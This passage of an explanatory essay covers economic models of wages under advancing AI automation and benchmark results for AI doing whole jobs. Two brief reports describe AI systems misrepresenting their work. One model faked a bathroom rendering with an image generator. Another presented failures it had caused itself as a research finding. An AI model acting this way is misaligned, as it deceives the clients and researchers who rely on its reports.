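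Legal responsibility protects jobs less than it seems to. A company can take responsibility for a wrong diagnosis, as the maker of IDx-DR did when it promised to compensate clinics for its software's mistakes. A rule that requires a professional's signature doesn't set how much time the professional must spend on each case. If a doctor used to review 100 cases a day and now signs 1,000 that software has prepared, a tenth as many doctors can legally handle the same number of cases. Employers who would save money without the rule also have a reason to lobby against it, as Katz did in New York.

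### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, extend the task model to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines master more complex tasks over time. The outcome for workers depends on how fast this happens and whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
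|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | More each year, but never everything | Grow almost as fast as output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks early on, then slower progress | Collapse, then recover |

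The periods of 20 and five years match Hinton's long and short estimates of when AGI will arrive, according to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Korinek describes a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and investment in machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages can fall if automation is too fast, even if machines never learn to do every human task.

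A simplified version of the model illustrates this. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, that each machine does as much as one worker at any task it can do, and that displaced workers move freely to the other tasks. A wage of 1 is what people would earn without machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 machines per worker | Wage with 9 machines per worker |
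|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.79 | 2.49 |
| 50% | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 2.28 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With three machines per worker, the wage reaches its lowest level when a quarter of tasks still need a person. So many people compete for those tasks that their labour is no longer scarce. If automation goes further, some of them work at tasks that machines can also do, for no more than it costs to use a machine. Tripling the number of machines more than doubles the wage at 75 percent automation but makes no difference at 90 percent or above.

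The sixth premise is therefore too weak to support the conclusion that workers will be all right, because people can keep a quarter of all tasks and still lose everything they had gained from working with machines.

### Pay when computing can do any work

Restrepo models the end of this process, when computers can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. What he calls bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to grow if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, in which he includes hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics, can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy expands.

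His main result is that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Bottleneck tasks protected workers in the O-ring models, but in his model they are the tasks firms have most reason to automate. Comparative advantage does not prevent this. If computers did half of the necessary work and people did the other half, the computers' output could grow every year while the people's output stayed fixed. The economy could keep growing only by using computers for both halves.

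People can still work and earn something, because each hour of their labour saves computing that has other uses. The limit on pay is

highest hourly wage = price of computing × computing needed to replace an hour of the work.

People can earn the most by doing the task that would cost the most to automate. If $2 of computing replaces an hour of bookkeeping and $15 of computing and robotics replaces an hour of home care, a bookkeeper who can also do care work can earn up to $15 an hour. Employers leave a task entirely to people only when wages are lower than the cost of automating it, so people may keep a task because it pays little.

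Pay also stops growing with the economy. If all human labour is worth as much as 100 units of computing, workers receive half of all income when the economy has 100 units of computing, a tenth when it has 900 and a hundredth when it has 9,900. Their wages are the same in all three cases, but their share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so their labour must be worth at least that much elsewhere. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for scarce resources such as land or energy, though he expects AI to help expand their supply.

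Restrepo's guarantee is also weak because the earlier economy in his proof has no computing at all, whereas today's workers already earn more because computers do some of the work. In the simplified version of Korinek and Suh's model, people earn 1 both without machines and when machines can do everything, but up to 3 in between. Restrepo's result therefore doesn't rule out a collapse in wages from their present level.

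How suddenly pay falls depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if computing is scarce, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout, although pay in particular occupations falls at times. If software is the limit, firms adopt each new program as soon as it works, and employment in that task drops at once. Workers whose last remaining task can't yet be automated earn a high wage because their skill is scarce, and they lose that premium as soon as a program can do the task.

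Restrepo cites estimates that all existing computers together perform about as many operations per second as 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, computing would stay scarce for a long time. But today's AI models serve hundreds of millions of people, so they evidently need far less for many tasks. Software is therefore probably the main obstacle to automating much office work.

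### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones expects the last tasks to take longer to automate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study production in which tasks cannot easily substitute for one another, so the slowest ones limit total output, as in the O-ring model. In American data, they find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve rapidly. They estimate that automation accounts for about half of past economic growth (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026).

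Very fast machines have not made people much richer. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, machines can do a share s of all work without limit and for free, and nothing else changes, output grows to 1 ÷ (1 − s) times its old level.

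| Share of work that becomes free and unlimited | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

Weak-link tasks raise the pay of people who can do them. In this calculation, machine output is free, so all the income goes to the people who do the remaining work. If machines did 99 percent of the work, the remaining workers would become enormously rich, unless so many others could do the same work that competition lowered their pay. Workers would lose this advantage once machines could do the last 1 percent too.

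The dispute over this model is mainly about timing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes the paper's figures. AI makes output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth might not be noticeable until after 2100. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario. At that rate, the economy would double in under six years instead of 35. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones and Tonetti's paper is a draft, and they warn that its numbers may change.

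| | Korinek and Suh | Restrepo | Jones and Tonetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks machines can do | All within 5 or 20 years, or never all | Eventually all, at some cost in computing | A growing share, with the hardest tasks holding out |
| What is scarce | Machines, if automation is fast | Computing | The tasks that are hardest to automate |
| Workers' pay | Collapses if automation outruns investment | No higher than the cost of replacing them | High for those who do the weak links, while these last |
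| Output | Depends on the scenario | Grows as fast as computing | Accelerates late |

Jones describes the decades in which some tasks still need people, and Restrepo describes the time after that, so they contradict each other less than their titles suggest. For someone starting a career now, it matters a great deal which period will cover most of their working life.

### Tests of AI on whole jobs and projects

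How close AI is to doing whole jobs is partly an empirical question, and scores on three tests meant to measure it have risen quickly.

| Test | Result at launch | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: share of tasks on which AI equals or beats a professional | 47.6% (September 2025) | 70.9% (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index: share of freelance projects that a client would accept | 2.5% (late 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
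| METR: length of task that AI completes half the time | 50 minutes (March 2025) | About a working week (November 2026) |

OpenAI's GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (Arora, *GDPVAL*, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2026). Each task takes an expert about seven hours. Graders compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model at launch (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had scored 70.9 percent.

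Newer scores are harder to compare with these. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with work by experts, lists 2026 models at 79 to 86 percent on the public tasks but 58 to 65 percent on its own unpublished extension of the test. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score of the listed models on the public tasks and the highest on the unpublished ones. The unpublished tasks may be harder, but developers may also have tuned their models to the public ones. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, but it compares models only with one another, not with people.

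Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 complete projects that freelancers had already sold on the platform Upwork, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. Three experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

By this standard, AI did much worse than on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Fable 5 a score of 15.8 percent, while Mercor's list gives the same model 78.6 percent on the public GDPval tasks. One reason is that a freelance project often requires several matching files made with professional software. When asked for a new version of a client's engagement ring, Fable 5 produced an attractive picture, but a close look at the 3D model showed careless work on the prongs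 that hold the stone. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and faked the picture with an image generator instead of using the model.

Four months later, Claude Fable 5.2 had the leading score, 41.3 percent, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent. The leading score has doubled about every three months and can double only once more before it nears 100 percent.

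The index also shows how success rates affect the two-dollar comparison. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If Fable 5 spent the full amount each time and succeeded at 15.8 percent of projects, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the freelancers charged an average of $633. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, each would cost about $360. The client would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

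METR instead measures the length of tasks AI can complete. It times human experts on software tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes and Chan, 2025) put the best models' time horizon at around 50 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

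This does not mean that AI can do a week of anybody's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can check. The human times come from capable newcomers, who take longer than employees who know the project. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. So progress from three minutes to half an hour was much easier than from half an hour to five hours. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones, so time horizons may be of little use for judging work outside software.

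*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

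### Ordinary work and the task of checking

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that a high score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI can do all the work of a profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. An accountant has to find out that a client's figures are missing, ask for them, notice that two departments disagree and persuade one of them to change its numbers. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work and projects that require direct contact with clients or whose success becomes clear only later. No one is liable for mistakes in any of the tests.

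Physical work may not stay safe from automation for long. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a test of controlling two robot arms, against 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But the test was a simulation, and an employer replacing a cleaner or a nurse would also need a reliable, affordable robot.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more realistic test, in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave AI models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as it would an employee's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, and presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. An employer would have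 sent all of this work back. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these newer models also fell short of the standard for employees in November.

Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A person still has to repair output that meets 65 percent of the requirements, but loses the task once the output reliably meets all of them.

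For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on AI's performance at more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI improves gradually across most tasks at once and seldom makes a sudden leap in a few. The gradual pace may give workers some warning, but because the improvement is so broad, they have fewer safe occupations to move to.

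AI has already created one large new task, checking its output. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this too. It built an AI judge that opened each project's files and decided whether a client would accept them, and adjusted the judge until its results matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models, the judge accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent. The judge missed faults because it could not use the professional software well enough to inspect the work, and the AI workers had made those faults because they could not use the software well enough either.

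People therefore still have this new task, which is consistent with the sixth premise. But they have it because of a weakness that developers are trying to remove, and AI already does part of the checking. In the same tests, a second AI reviewed each project like a demanding client and sent it back for revision, which improved the results. When AI can use the software as well as a professional, it will probably get better at judging the projects as it gets better at doing them.
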